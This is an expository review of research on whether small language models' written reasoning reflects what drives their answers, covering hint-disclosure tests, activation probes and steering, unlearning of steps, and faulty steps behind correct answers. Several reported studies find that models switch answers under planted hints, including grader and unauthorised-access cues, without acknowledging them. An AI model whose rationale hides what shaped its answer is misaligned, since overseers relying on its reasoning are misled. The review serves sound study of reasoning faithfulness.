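Box tracking is a simple case of serial computation, in which each state depends on the one before. Swap πₜ changes the arrangement *s*ₜ₋₁ into *s*ₜ = πₜ(*s*ₜ₋₁). A model that has written down *s*ₜ₋₁ needs to perform only one swap to write the next line, whereas a model that answers directly has to combine all the swaps within a fixed number of layers.

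Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that without written steps, a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can solve only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve (the class TC⁰). Adding steps helps little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If it grows in proportion to the input's length, the transformer can simulate any machine with a finite number of states, such as one that tracks the 24 arrangements of the boxes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that *T* written steps let a transformer simulate any circuit with *T* logic gates, one gate per step. They also trained small transformers to combine permutations of five objects. Only the models trained with written steps learned the task well,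 while accuracy without steps mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5.

None of this proves that four boxes require written steps. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) showed that fixed-depth shortcuts exist for any number of steps if the permutations form a solvable group. The permutations of four objects form such a group, but those of five do not, and a standard conjecture implies that no such shortcut exists for five. Xin tried five boxes in pilot tests, but the small models hardly ever wrote a correct step.

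Problems this short don't require a fixed-depth shortcut. A network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs and then combine the results, so 24 swaps would take five rounds, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. The calculated limits on how much a model can compute without writing are also far too high to explain the failure. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) estimates that Gemma 3 12B, which Xin also tested, can perform at most 8,754 basic operations in sequence before it has to write a token.

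The chance-level scores therefore reflect what these models have learned, and different training could change those scores. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) reports that language models trained or fine-tuned to track permutations learn to combine them internally. One of the methods they learn starts with the same odd-or-even rule that would have doubled the guessing score in Xin's puzzle.

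Ordinary training does not seem to teach this, even to larger models. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models from 4B to 32B on a puzzle about rotating an object with 60 possible orientations. When the researchers removed the written reasoning, no model scored above 3.0%, even on versions that have a fixed-depth shortcut. Guessing would score 1.7%.

They also tested four reasoning models on MATH-500, which is closer to the problems that people give to 7B models. The models ranged from 1.5B to 32B parameters, and one had 7B. When they replaced the finished reasoning with filler and forced an immediate answer, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. The models therefore needed the content of the written reasoning to solve most of the problems they had answered correctly. Shuffling the sentences in the reasoning changed accuracy by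 at most 4.5 points, probably because the model could still find the sentence that stated the answer.

Errors accumulate on long problems, so written steps do not guarantee success. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tested models on documents with 1,000 room swaps. Three of ten models solved all five documents by reasoning alone, while five solved at most one.

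### Differences from ordinary zero-shot prompting

Xin's prompt contains three worked examples, with two, three and four swaps, so the experiment is few-shot. The examples set a format in which every line repeats the whole state, and they may also teach the model to continue from the latest line. With only "Let's think step by step", a model might write just the two letters that moved, and would then have to find the others in earlier lines. So the 94.1% for Qwen3-8B is probably close to a best case for reliance.

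Xin also turned off Qwen3's thinking mode. With thinking on, the model could check a supplied step before continuing and might repair more edits.

Xin ran the experiments on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory and compressed models that did not fit by storing their weights in 4 bits instead of 16. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B need about 16 GB for their weights alone, so they were almost certainly compressed. Compression lowered post-trained Qwen3-4B's prefix accuracy from 96.2% to 88.3% and its follows-edit rate from 91.3% to 86.9%, so the 8B models might score somewhat higher uncompressed.

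The study is a preprint by one independent researcher and covers one puzzle, one kind of edit and greedy decoding. Xin has released the problems, outputs and analysis code, including results for each number of swaps. Other researchers could use these to check directly whether models follow fewer edits on the two-swap problems that they can solve without written steps.

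## Answers settled by something the rationale does not mention

A 7B model's rationale often omits a hint that changed the answer, and the model may already favor an answer before it writes anything. The written steps may still affect the answer in either case. In the box puzzle, only the starting arrangement and the swaps should have mattered. An ordinary exam question has no such list of influences, so researchers add an influence to the prompt or look for one inside the network.

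### Hints planted in the prompt

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced the prompt version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they gave larger models prompts that either attributed an answer to an expert or included worked examples whose answers followed a pattern of positions. These cues shifted the models' answers on tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, but the rationales did not mention the cues.

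Later studies measure how often this happens. The model first answers a question without a hint. The experimenters then add a hint that points to a different option and keep only the cases in which the model switches to that option. The disclosure rate is

(switched to the hinted option and acknowledged the hint) / (switched to the hinted option).

If a hint changes 120 of 500 answers and the rationale acknowledges the hint in 30 of those cases, the acknowledgment rate is 25%. The other 380 questions are excluded, so the rate does not measure how easily hints sway the model. Young reports that Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both much larger reasoning models.

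### Disclosure in twelve reasoning models

Young ran the test on twelve reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, using 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and the hardest part of GPQA. Each hint pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option. Two automated methods judged whether the rationale acknowledged the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgment. Three other language models then voted on the cases without a match.

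| Hint | Acknowledged, Claude's judgment (%) | Acknowledged, phrase search and vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| A metadata tag lists this option as the answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4 | 88.4 |

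The two methods' results differ by 43 points on the professor hint. A rationale that mentions the professor but justifies the answer with physics alone passes the phrase search but may fail Claude's stricter test. Almost every model that switched mentioned the professor, so a reader of the rationale would at least have seen the hint.

Hints changed about a quarter of the answers from the two smallest models, OLMo-3-7B-Think and Nemotron-Nano-9B. In those cases, the models' rationales acknowledged the hint 56.9% and 60.9% of the time, respectively, by Claude's judgment, and 80.2% and 67.4% by the other method. The rationales therefore failed to acknowledge the hint in about 20% to 43% of these cases, depending on the model and method.

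It is unclear whether model size affects the scores. In a linear fit, the number of parameters active for each token explains only 7% of the variation among the twelve models. Within the OLMo family, the 32B model scored 24 points higher than the 7B model when Claude did the scoring (81.0% against 56.9%) but 8 points lower under the other method (71.9% against 80.2%). Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh place to first when the method changes, although Young considers the ranking of models stable across the two.

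Young concludes that training method and model family predict disclosure better than size does. The evidence for training method is weak, because the study lists reinforcement learning as the training method of both the best model (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, 89.9%) and the worst (Seed-1.6-Flash, 39.7%). Six of the nine families have only one model in the study, so their influence can't be separated from that model's other characteristics.

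A model can also switch to the hinted option by chance, and then there is nothing to disclose. A sixth hint type gives a rough estimate of how often this happens. It contained no text and only moved the target option to first place, and the models switched to the target in 186 of 5,976 runs (3%). The hint about an earlier conversation produced 650 switches. If 186 of those were also unrelated to the hint, the disclosure rate for the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the same questions would give a better estimate of chance switching.

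The wording of the hints matters too. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate in Young's study was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints, along with possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

### The same test on an ordinary 8B model

Hint tests on 7B models without special reasoning training seem to be rare. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) included one such model, Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of Llama 3.1 8B, and used questions from OpenBookQA, ARC-Easy and StrategyQA. One hint cited a Stanford professor, and another put the answer in a metadata tag. A third marked the suggested option with black squares, after four worked examples in which the squares marked the correct option.

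The counts in the table are sums of the published counts for the three datasets, which together contain 3,105 questions. A rationale is "usable" if the researchers could use it in a later test that replaced the reasoning with dots.

| Hint | Switched to the hinted option | Acknowledged the hint | Did not acknowledge it | Of these, usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 676 | 33 | 643 | 118 |
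| Metadata tag | 1,706 | 2 | 1,704 | 139 |
| Black squares | 156 | 0 | 156 | 16 |

Llama 3 8B acknowledged the professor hint in only 5% of the cases where it switched its answer, and it almost never acknowledged the other two hints. But about nine in ten of the rationales that failed the test were unusable, largely because the model had written nothing or had only repeated the end-of-response marker. Those cases are in effect direct answers that a hint influenced, so they provide little evidence of how the model explains its answers.

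Leaving them out raises the disclosure rate for the professor hint to 33 of 151, or 22%, which is still low. The rate for the metadata tag stays below 2%. Excluding them also leaves very few rationales for judging how ordinary 7B models behave.

The judge, a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model, was also unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava compared its verdicts with their own on 100 rationales from the three small models in the study. The published error rates are consistent with the researchers finding 16 acknowledgments and the judge finding 14, with only 5 found by both. The judge's overall rate of acknowledgments may therefore be about right even though many of its individual verdicts are wrong.

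Zaman and Srivastava argue that a rationale can be incomplete without being unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. To test this, they sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* rationales accompanying a switch would mention the hint. With the professor hint and *k* = 16, this chance was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for Llama 3 8B. For the other two hints, extra samples made little difference.

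They see the rise as a sign of incompleteness, but the measure has to rise with *k* whenever the disclosure rate is above zero. If every rationale had an independent 4% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.96¹⁶, or 48%. The flat results for the other hints could mean that their disclosure rates were close to zero. In either case, a user who reads a single rationale will usually see no mention of the hint.

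### A hint that works through the rationale

A stronger argument comes from swapping rationales between prompts. Suppose the model gives the hinted option a probability of 0.10 when it sees the original question and its original rationale. In this invented example, adding the hint but keeping the original rationale raises the probability to 0.25. Removing the hint but supplying the rationale that the model wrote under its influence gives 0.40. Then

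direct effect = 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15,

indirect effect = 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.

The indirect effect is the part of the hint's influence that passes through the written reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava measured the direct and indirect effects for rationales that didn't mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was significantly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets. For Llama 3 8B, it was larger than the direct effect on OpenBookQA and StrategyQA. With the metadata tag, which reveals the answer, the direct effect was usually larger.

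In one printed example, the model took "electrical path" to mean a physical path that must stay clear, which supported the hinted option. The rationale did not mention the hint that had shaped it, as in the invented physics example, where a hint led to an argument about friction.

Two weaknesses limit what this proves about Llama 3 8B. The model produced only 24 usable rationales that didn't acknowledge the hint on OpenBookQA and 16 on StrategyQA, so the comparison between direct and indirect effects probably rests on very few cases. Some rationales also state the answer, which the model could copy without following the argument. Replacing the rationale with dots but keeping the hint changed the answer in 53 of the 118 usable professor cases. In the other 65, the hint was enough to produce the answer without any reasoning.

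### Decoding the answer before the rationale begins

An answer can also be settled early without any hint. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) looked for signs of this inside five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, including Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The prompts contained four worked examples, so the results are few-shot.

As a model processes text, it holds a long list of numbers for each token, called activations, which every layer updates. The researchers recorded the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the model began its rationale. They then let it write the rationale and answer. From 500 training questions, they averaged the activations that preceded a "yes" (**μ**_yes) and those that preceded a "no" (**μ**_no). The difference between the averages is a direction:

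**w** = **μ**_yes − **μ**_no.

The more closely the activations for a new question point along **w**, the more likely the final answer should be "yes". This kind of detector is called a probe. The researchers randomly varied which of the two options was A, so a preference for one letter could not have produced the result.

The table lists accuracy in percent, first for direct answers and then for answers with a rationale. AUC means the same as ROC-AUC in the dementia study, so guessing would give 0.5.

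| Task | Gemma 2 9B, accuracy | AUC | Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a sentence contain an anachronism? | 87.4 → 87.8 | 0.999 | 75.2 → 87.0 | 1.000 |
| Is an action socially acceptable? | 89.8 → 88.6 | 0.996 | 87.0 → 86.4 | 0.998 |
| Is a sentence about sports plausible? | 77.8 → 89.0 | 0.956 | 79.6 → 87.0 | 0.961 |
| Does a statement about an ordering follow? | 65.4 → 89.6 | 0.878 | 78.4 → 88.6 | 0.778 |

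The activations predicted Qwen's answers, including its mistakes, so the probe was not just detecting anachronisms. Its AUC was 1.000. Qwen got 13% of those questions wrong, so a probe that detected only anachronisms would have reached an AUC of about 0.87, assuming the errors were split evenly between the two answers.

The probe was weakest on the ordering puzzles, where Gemma gained 24 points from writing a rationale. That pattern would make sense if the model works out those answers as it writes. The published AUCs come from the best layer for each task, which may inflate these weaker scores slightly.

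The answer a model leans toward before writing a rationale can also differ from the one it would give if it had to answer immediately. On the anachronism task, Qwen's accuracy was 11.8 points higher with a rationale than without one, so the two prompts must have led to different answers on at least 59 of the 500 test questions. Yet the model's activations before the rationale predicted its answer afterward almost perfectly. The direct prompt used worked examples with the reasoning removed, so the reasoning in the other prompt's examples may have helped the model before it wrote any of its own.

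### Steering the answer

To test whether the decoded direction helps produce the answer or only predicts it, Cox and colleagues changed the activations at every token the model generated, adding a multiple of **w** to push toward "yes" or subtracting it to push toward "no". They started with questions the model had answered correctly. As a control, they made equally large changes in random directions orthogonal to **w**.

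For every model and task, steering along **w** changed more answers than random pushes did, so the direction has a specific influence on the answer. The gap was especially clear for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, whose answers changed less under random pushes. Across the five models, strong random pushes changed up to about half of the answers, as would happen if a model were guessing between two options.

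The steered rationales were often strange. When steered to call a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible, a model wrote that he is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, because the model invents a premise to support the answer. On a puzzle about fruit prices, Gemma 2 2B correctly wrote that limes are the cheapest, then concluded that "limes is the cheapest" is implausible. The researchers call this non-entailment, because the conclusion does not follow from true premises.

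The paper takes the invented but coherent arguments as evidence that steering leaves the model's reasoning ability intact. However, when another language model classified the rationales in a sample of 200 steered responses, it labelled 47 as confabulation only, 40 as non-entailment only and 108 as both. Many of the steered rationales were therefore bad reasoning, although about one label in five changed when the classifier labelled the same responses again.

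The method also can't show when the model settled on its answer. The researchers kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have pushed the answer token directly. This would explain the limes case even if the model hadn't committed to an answer early. They acknowledge the problem and suggest stopping the steering before the final answer phrase. If the answers still changed, the steering must have influenced them through the rationale or through activations computed while the model wrote it.

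### Unlearning one step

A model can fill in a deleted reasoning step because its parameters still contain the knowledge behind it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, changed the parameters instead of deleting steps from the text.

Suppose a model says that a copper wire will complete a circuit, and one step of its rationale is "Copper conducts electricity." The researchers make the model unlearn that step by training it to give the sentence's content words lower probability, with a penalty that keeps its other predictions close to the original. They then ask the question again, requiring a direct answer. If the answer changes, they count the step as faithful, meaning that it expressed knowledge the model was using. They restore the original model before unlearning the next step. A rationale counts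 as faithful if unlearning at least one of its steps changes the answer.

The prompts were zero-shot. The table shows the percentage of rationales for which unlearning changed the answer, and the result of a test in which GPT-4o mini inserted a mistake into one step.

| Dataset | Llama 3 8B, unlearning | Llama 3 8B, mistake | Mistral 7B, unlearning | Mistral 7B, mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 39.6 | 16.2 | 40.0 | 31.6 |
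| OpenBookQA | 44.3 | 18.0 | 60.0 | 35.7 |
| Sports | 29.3 | 29.9 | 45.3 | 36.8 |
| StrategyQA | 30.7 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 30.2 |

In six of the eight comparisons, unlearning changed the answer more often than the inserted mistake did. Tutek and colleagues conclude that tests on the text alone may underestimate faithfulness. Unlearning had an advantage, though, because it could change the answer at any step, whereas the other test altered only one step.

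Unlearning a step could also change answers by damaging the model in general. MMLU scores hardly moved, with Llama 3 8B going from 63.9% to 63.8%. On 20 unrelated questions from the same dataset, between 95% and 98% of the two models' answers stayed the same after a step was unlearned. But a rationale has several steps, and unlearning each one is another chance to change the answer by accident. For Llama on OpenBookQA, with about five steps per rationale and 97.7% of unrelated answers unchanged, the chance of at least one accidental change is 1 − 0.977⁵, or about 11%. The same calculation gives between 8% and 23% across the eight combinations. All eight results are clearly higher, so accidental damage probably explains only part of them.

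Tutek and colleagues describe their percentages as a lower bound. An unchanged answer may mean that the rationale was unfaithful, but it may also mean the unlearning was too weak or the model had another route to the same answer. The true figure could also be lower, because possible side effects of unlearning could change answers too. Unlearning an unrelated sentence that shares the step's vocabulary would help show whether this happens.

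The test covers only questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a rationale, so it leaves out every case in which writing the steps changed the answer. Because the model answers directly after the unlearning, the test shows whether the rationale describes knowledge that the direct answer depends on, but not whether writing the rationale affects the answer. A rationale written for an answer that was already determined could therefore pass if it described the knowledge that produced that answer.

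Zaman and Srivastava applied the same method to rationales that did not acknowledge a hint. For Llama 3 8B with the professor hint, unlearning a step changed the answer in 49 of the 58 usable cases. The steps apparently contained knowledge that affected the answer, but the 58 cases are a small share of the 643 rationales that omitted the hint.

Tutek and colleagues asked participants to rate how well a reasoning step supported the model's answer, using 100 examples. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning the step, so a step that seems to support the answer may have little effect on it.

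### Shared concepts and their effect

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares rationales with models' direct answers by testing whether both activate the same internal concepts. It covers five models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B, on questions from GSM8K, LogiQA, OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy.

They ran each question with and without a rationale and recorded the activations at the point where the model gives its answer. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained for the purpose, then broke the activations down into a small number of active features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. The researchers measured how much the features overlapped between the two runs. Next, they removed the shared features from the direct run and measured the drop in the probability of the answer:

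Δ*p* = *P*(answer) − *P*(answer with shared features removed).

If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30, Δ*p* is 0.60, and the direct answer depended heavily on those features.

Overlap was generally high but barely predicted the effect of removal. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median Δ*p*, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. Seeing the same concepts in both runs is therefore poor evidence that those concepts drive the answer.

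The shared features did matter as a group. Removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared features had almost no effect, while removing the most strongly active features had slightly more effect than removing the shared ones. The effect of the shared features was usually greatest in the middle to late layers. It was concentrated in a few layers in Llama 3.1 8B and spread over most layers in the Qwen3 models. In a case study, some of the features with a strong effect corresponded to concepts the rationale never mentioned.

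Wang and colleagues treat a large Δ*p* as evidence of a faithful rationale, but some of the shared features may simply represent the answer itself. They used only questions on which both runs gave the same answer, and they took the activations just before the model gave it. Removing features that represent the answer would lower its probability even if the rationale had contributed nothing. Taking the features from the middle of the rationale, before it states an answer, would be a stricter test.

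### Overturning an early answer

If an answer is already fixed before the rationale begins, a different rationale shouldn't change it. Cox and colleagues tested this on the same tasks they used for the probes. For each model and task, they took 50 correct responses and replaced the rationale with either dots or a misleading version. GPT-5 wrote the misleading versions by making small changes, such as adding a negation, so that the reasoning implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed.

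| Task | Gemma 2 9B, dots | Gemma 2 9B, misleading | Qwen 2.5 7B, dots | Qwen 2.5 7B, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2 | 70 | 6 | 78 |
| Social acceptability | 0 | 18 | 0 | 14 |
| Sports | 52 | 54 | 10 | 42 |
| Ordering | 20 | 38 | 10 | 36 |

On the anachronism task, the probe predicted Qwen's answers almost perfectly. Replacing the rationale with dots changed only 3 of 50 answers, but a misleading rationale changed 39. As in the box puzzle, the model followed written steps that it did not need.

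Gemma's results on the sports task also suggest that an answer can be predictable without being fixed. Its answers were predictable with an AUC of 0.956, but replacing the rationale with dots changed 52% of them. The dots may have confused the model, since it was 77.8% accurate when a differently worded prompt asked for a direct answer. But that was 11 points below its accuracy with a rationale, so the reasoning seems to have affected some answers.

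The evidence that rationales are post hoc is strongest for the questions about social acceptability. Both models' answers were almost perfectly predictable before they wrote a rationale, writing one slightly lowered accuracy, and removing it changed none of the 50 answers. Even on these questions, however, altering a few words of the rationale changed 7 of Qwen's answers and 9 of Gemma's.

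## Correct answers with faulty steps

A 7B model can write a wrong step and still give the right answer, but estimates of how often this happens range from a few percent to well over half. The highest estimates come from *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026), which used language models to score each step. Human experts found far fewer faults in similar solutions to grade-school problems. Both approaches count a faulty step even if the answer didn't rely on it.

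### The Reasoning Integrity Score

Advani collected 10,734 rationales from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The questions came from GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Each model answered about 300 questions per dataset with a basic step-by-step prompt and again under three modified conditions.

Three language models judged each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and the majority verdict set the step's score. The Reasoning Integrity Score is the average score of a rationale's steps, and Advani calls a rationale flawed if this average is below 0.8. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that had a flawed rationale.

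| Dataset | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 59.2 | 44.3 | 62.7 | 55.4 |
| ARC | 47.0 | 45.8 | 61.4 | 51.4 |
| HotpotQA | 59.4 | 60.5 | 83.8 | 67.9 |
| Average | 55.2 | 50.2 | 69.3 | 58.2 |

Advani also sorted 1,000 flawed steps by type. Under the basic prompt, 60.3% were calculation errors (a category that includes misapplied facts), 25.2% were invented information and 14.3% were invalid inferences.

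To illustrate the problem, the paper describes a model asked to find 15% of 80. The model multiplies 80 by 0.2, writes that the product is 12, and answers 12. Advani points out that the model should have used 0.15. But 80 × 0.2 is 16, so a second error cancels the first. If a model really wrote this, the answer cannot have come from the written calculation.

### One wrong step in four or five

With a cutoff of 0.8, whether a rationale counts as flawed depends heavily on how many steps it has. A four-step rationale with one wrong step averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, but a five-step rationale with one wrong step averages exactly 0.80 and passes, as does a ten-step rationale with two wrong steps.

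Length alone may not explain why Qwen's rate is highest. Advani suggests that its longer rationales leave more room for errors, but longer rationales also need more errors to fall below the cutoff. If each step had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 34% of four-step rationales would count as flawed, since a single error is enough, but only 8% of five-step rationales would, since they need two.

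By the same calculation, an average rate of 55.4% on GSM8K means the judges would have had to reject about 18% of the steps if every rationale had four steps, or 34% if every rationale had five. Such high error rates are hard to believe because all of these rationales ended in the correct answer.

Advani tested cutoffs from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between catching flawed reasoning and avoiding false alarms. But measuring false alarms requires knowing which rationales are flawed, and the paper describes no human labels that could show this.

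### What the judges were asked

The judges' agreement, measured on 500 steps, had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.657. Kappa compares the observed agreement *P*ₒ with the agreement *P*ₑ expected by chance:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

If the judges accepted 80% of steps, two of them would agree by chance 68% of the time, and a kappa of 0.657 would mean that they agreed on 89% of steps. If their disagreements were also independent, two judges would differ on at least one step in 44% of five-step rationales, and one step can change the verdict on a rationale near the cutoff.

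Agreement between judges also doesn't show that they are right. Advani does not report a human check of the judges' verdicts, but *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) does. Its judge was a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A human inspector confirmed that all 180 responses the judge had flagged contained wrong steps. Of 30 responses it had passed, 29 had no errors and one was ambiguous. The inspector saw the judge's verdicts, which may have encouraged agreement, but a language model can apparently detect faulty steps well.

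The wording of Advani's judging prompt is a bigger concern. According to the supplement, the judge was given a "context" and had to say whether it "fully and correctly supported" the step, answering only yes or no. A true statement that the model learned in training could fail this test if the context did not contain it. This could explain why HotpotQA, which depends most on outside facts, has the highest rate of flawed rationales.

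The supplement also contradicts the main text on basic points. The main text names GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash as judges, while the supplement names DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A yes-or-no answer cannot produce a score of 0.5. The main text says the tested models used greedy decoding, but the supplement gives typical temperatures of 0.7 to 1.0, which make the output partly random. The published percentages are therefore hard to interpret and even harder to reproduce.

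### Human checks

The best evidence from human reviewers comes from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which collected solutions to mathematics problems from twelve Qwen and Llama models, including five with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Experts with doctoral-level training looked for the first wrong step in each solution. Three experts checked each solution at first, and up to two more joined until three agreed.

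| Problems | Correct answers checked | With at least one faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 51.8% |

The last two sets consist of olympiad-level problems. The rate rises steeply with difficulty. Zheng and colleagues found this pattern in every model, and no model stood out as especially prone to such errors. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports the same trend, based on manual checks of correct answers from one model, Qwen 2.5 Math 7B.

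On GSM8K, Advani's average is about sixteen times the human annotators' figure, even though the annotators applied a stricter standard. They counted a solution as faulty if it contained even one error, and they could also object to missing justifications.

The difference in models does not explain the gap. Only seven of the correct GSM8K answers in *ProcessBench* had a faulty step. The published counts include 28 faultless solutions from Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both of which Advani tested. Even if those two models had written all seven faulty solutions, their combined rate would be 20% (7 out of 35), compared with the 59.2% and 62.7% that Advani reports.

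The annotators discarded about 30% of all solutions because they could not agree, and these may have contained more errors than the rest. But even if they had discarded 30% of the GSM8K solutions with correct answers, and all of those had contained faulty steps, the share of correct answers with faulty steps would be only about 32%. They probably discarded far fewer, since the first three annotators agreed on 95.9% of the error-free GSM8K solutions that remained.

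Older human checks also found lower rates. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), the share of correct answers with faulty steps ranged from 3.7% to 19.8% across several versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) found errors in 24 of 154 (15.6%) solutions in which current frontier models correctly answered very hard physics questions. In its pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error. Scores based on individual steps therefore depend on the harder of these two judgments.

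Lucky answers should also be more common on multiple-choice questions, as Wei, Wang and colleagues expected. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced how errors spread through the reasoning of larger models. In Qwen 2.5 32B and DeepSeek V3, errors were much less likely to spread on the multiple-choice GPQA than on AIME problems, which require a number. Advani's averages show the opposite pattern, with flawed rationales behind a smaller share of correct answers on the multiple-choice ARC (51.4%) than on GSM8K (55.4%). This is another sign that the score reflects more than faulty reasoning.

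### Checking steps with a solver

Formal verification uses a solver, rather than a language model, to check whether an inference is valid. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits each step into the premises it uses, any unstated assumptions and a conclusion. A language model translates these into formulas. The solver then adds the negation of the conclusion and looks for a contradiction. For example, "Alex is a dompus" follows from "Alex is a tumpus" and "every tumpus is a dompus" because "Alex is not a dompus" contradicts those premises.

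Hu and colleagues report accuracy and a second score that weights each correct answer by the share of its steps that the solver verified. Dividing this score by accuracy gives the average share of verified steps behind correct answers. The table shows the average percentage of steps that the solver did not verify, with accuracy in brackets.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
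| PrOntoQA | 33.4 (85.0) | 16.2 (68.0) | 34.8 (92.0) |
| ProofWriter, rule-based deduction | 38.7 (59.8) | 28.8 (27.1) | 33.7 (63.3) |
| FOLIO | 42.5 (48.3) | 31.9 (48.3) | 46.4 (59.5) |
| LogiQA | 43.6 (46.0) | 36.6 (44.3) | 52.0 (51.7) |

These figures look closer to Advani's, but they count steps rather than rationales. An unverified step is also not necessarily wrong, because the translation may have failed or the solver may have been unable to decide. Gemini 2.5 got 99% of the PrOntoQA problems right, yet 64% of its steps were unverified. Mistral 7B had the lowest accuracy of the three small models on that task but also the fewest unverified steps. On another benchmark, Qwen 2.5 7B was scored as 100% unverified because it answered without writing any steps.

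Translating reasoning into formal language is difficult. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) required a model to follow its reasoning with a complete proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The success rates on two sets of logic problems were 13.8% and 4.4%. Because translation can fail even when the reasoning is valid, the solver results are best read as an upper limit on invalid inferences, and only if the translations that passed were accurate.

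### Asking the model to check itself

Advani tested three ways to improve the rationales. The first was a prompt to review the reasoning for flaws after solving the problem, and the second was a prompt to verify each step before moving on. For the third, Advani gave the model ground-truth text to reason from, using the supporting sentences for HotpotQA and a breakdown of the solution for GSM8K and ARC. Advani calls this third method retrieval-augmented generation, although that term normally means searching a collection of documents and no search took place.

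Advani reports the effects as Cohen's *d*, the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation:

| Intervention | Effect on the Reasoning Integrity Score (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Self-critique | −0.14 on average |
| Verifying each step | −0.15 on average |
| Supplied text, GSM8K | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Supplied text, HotpotQA | 0.51 to 0.93 |
| Supplied text, ARC | about 0 |

The two checking prompts lowered the score in 78% of the comparisons, but the average effects are small. If the standard deviation were 0.3, a *d* of −0.15 would mean a drop of 0.045 in the score, or about one extra wrong step in every four or five rationales of five steps. The abstract gives a range of −0.14 to −0.33 for these prompts. Advani reported only effects with enough statistical power, calculated after the experiment, which tends to leave out the weakest effects.

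The loss may also come from the scoring. When a model reviews its work in the same response, the scoring program may treat sentences of the review as further steps. A strict judge might then reject a sentence like "I have checked the calculation", which the context can't support, even if the solution was flawless. Scoring only the steps before the review would show whether the reasoning itself got worse.

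The gains from the supplied text have a similar problem. If the judges compared the steps with the same text, a model could raise its score by repeating that text. Advani acknowledges that perfect retrieval gives an upper limit on the benefit, but copying a problem's solution is also a different task from solving the problem using background facts.

Advani attributes the failure of self-critique to "pseudo-reflection", in which small models produce text that resembles a review and introduce new errors. The evidence is that calculation errors fell from 60.3% to 56.1% of flawed steps while invented information rose from 25.2% to 27.2%. But these are shares of a total, so when one falls, at least one other must rise, and without the totals nobody can tell whether an intervention introduced new errors. With supplied text, for example, calculation errors fell to 52.7% and invented information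 rose to 29.7%. If the number of flawed steps had dropped from 1,000 to 700, cases of invented information would have fallen from 252 to 208.

### Why small models need an outside check

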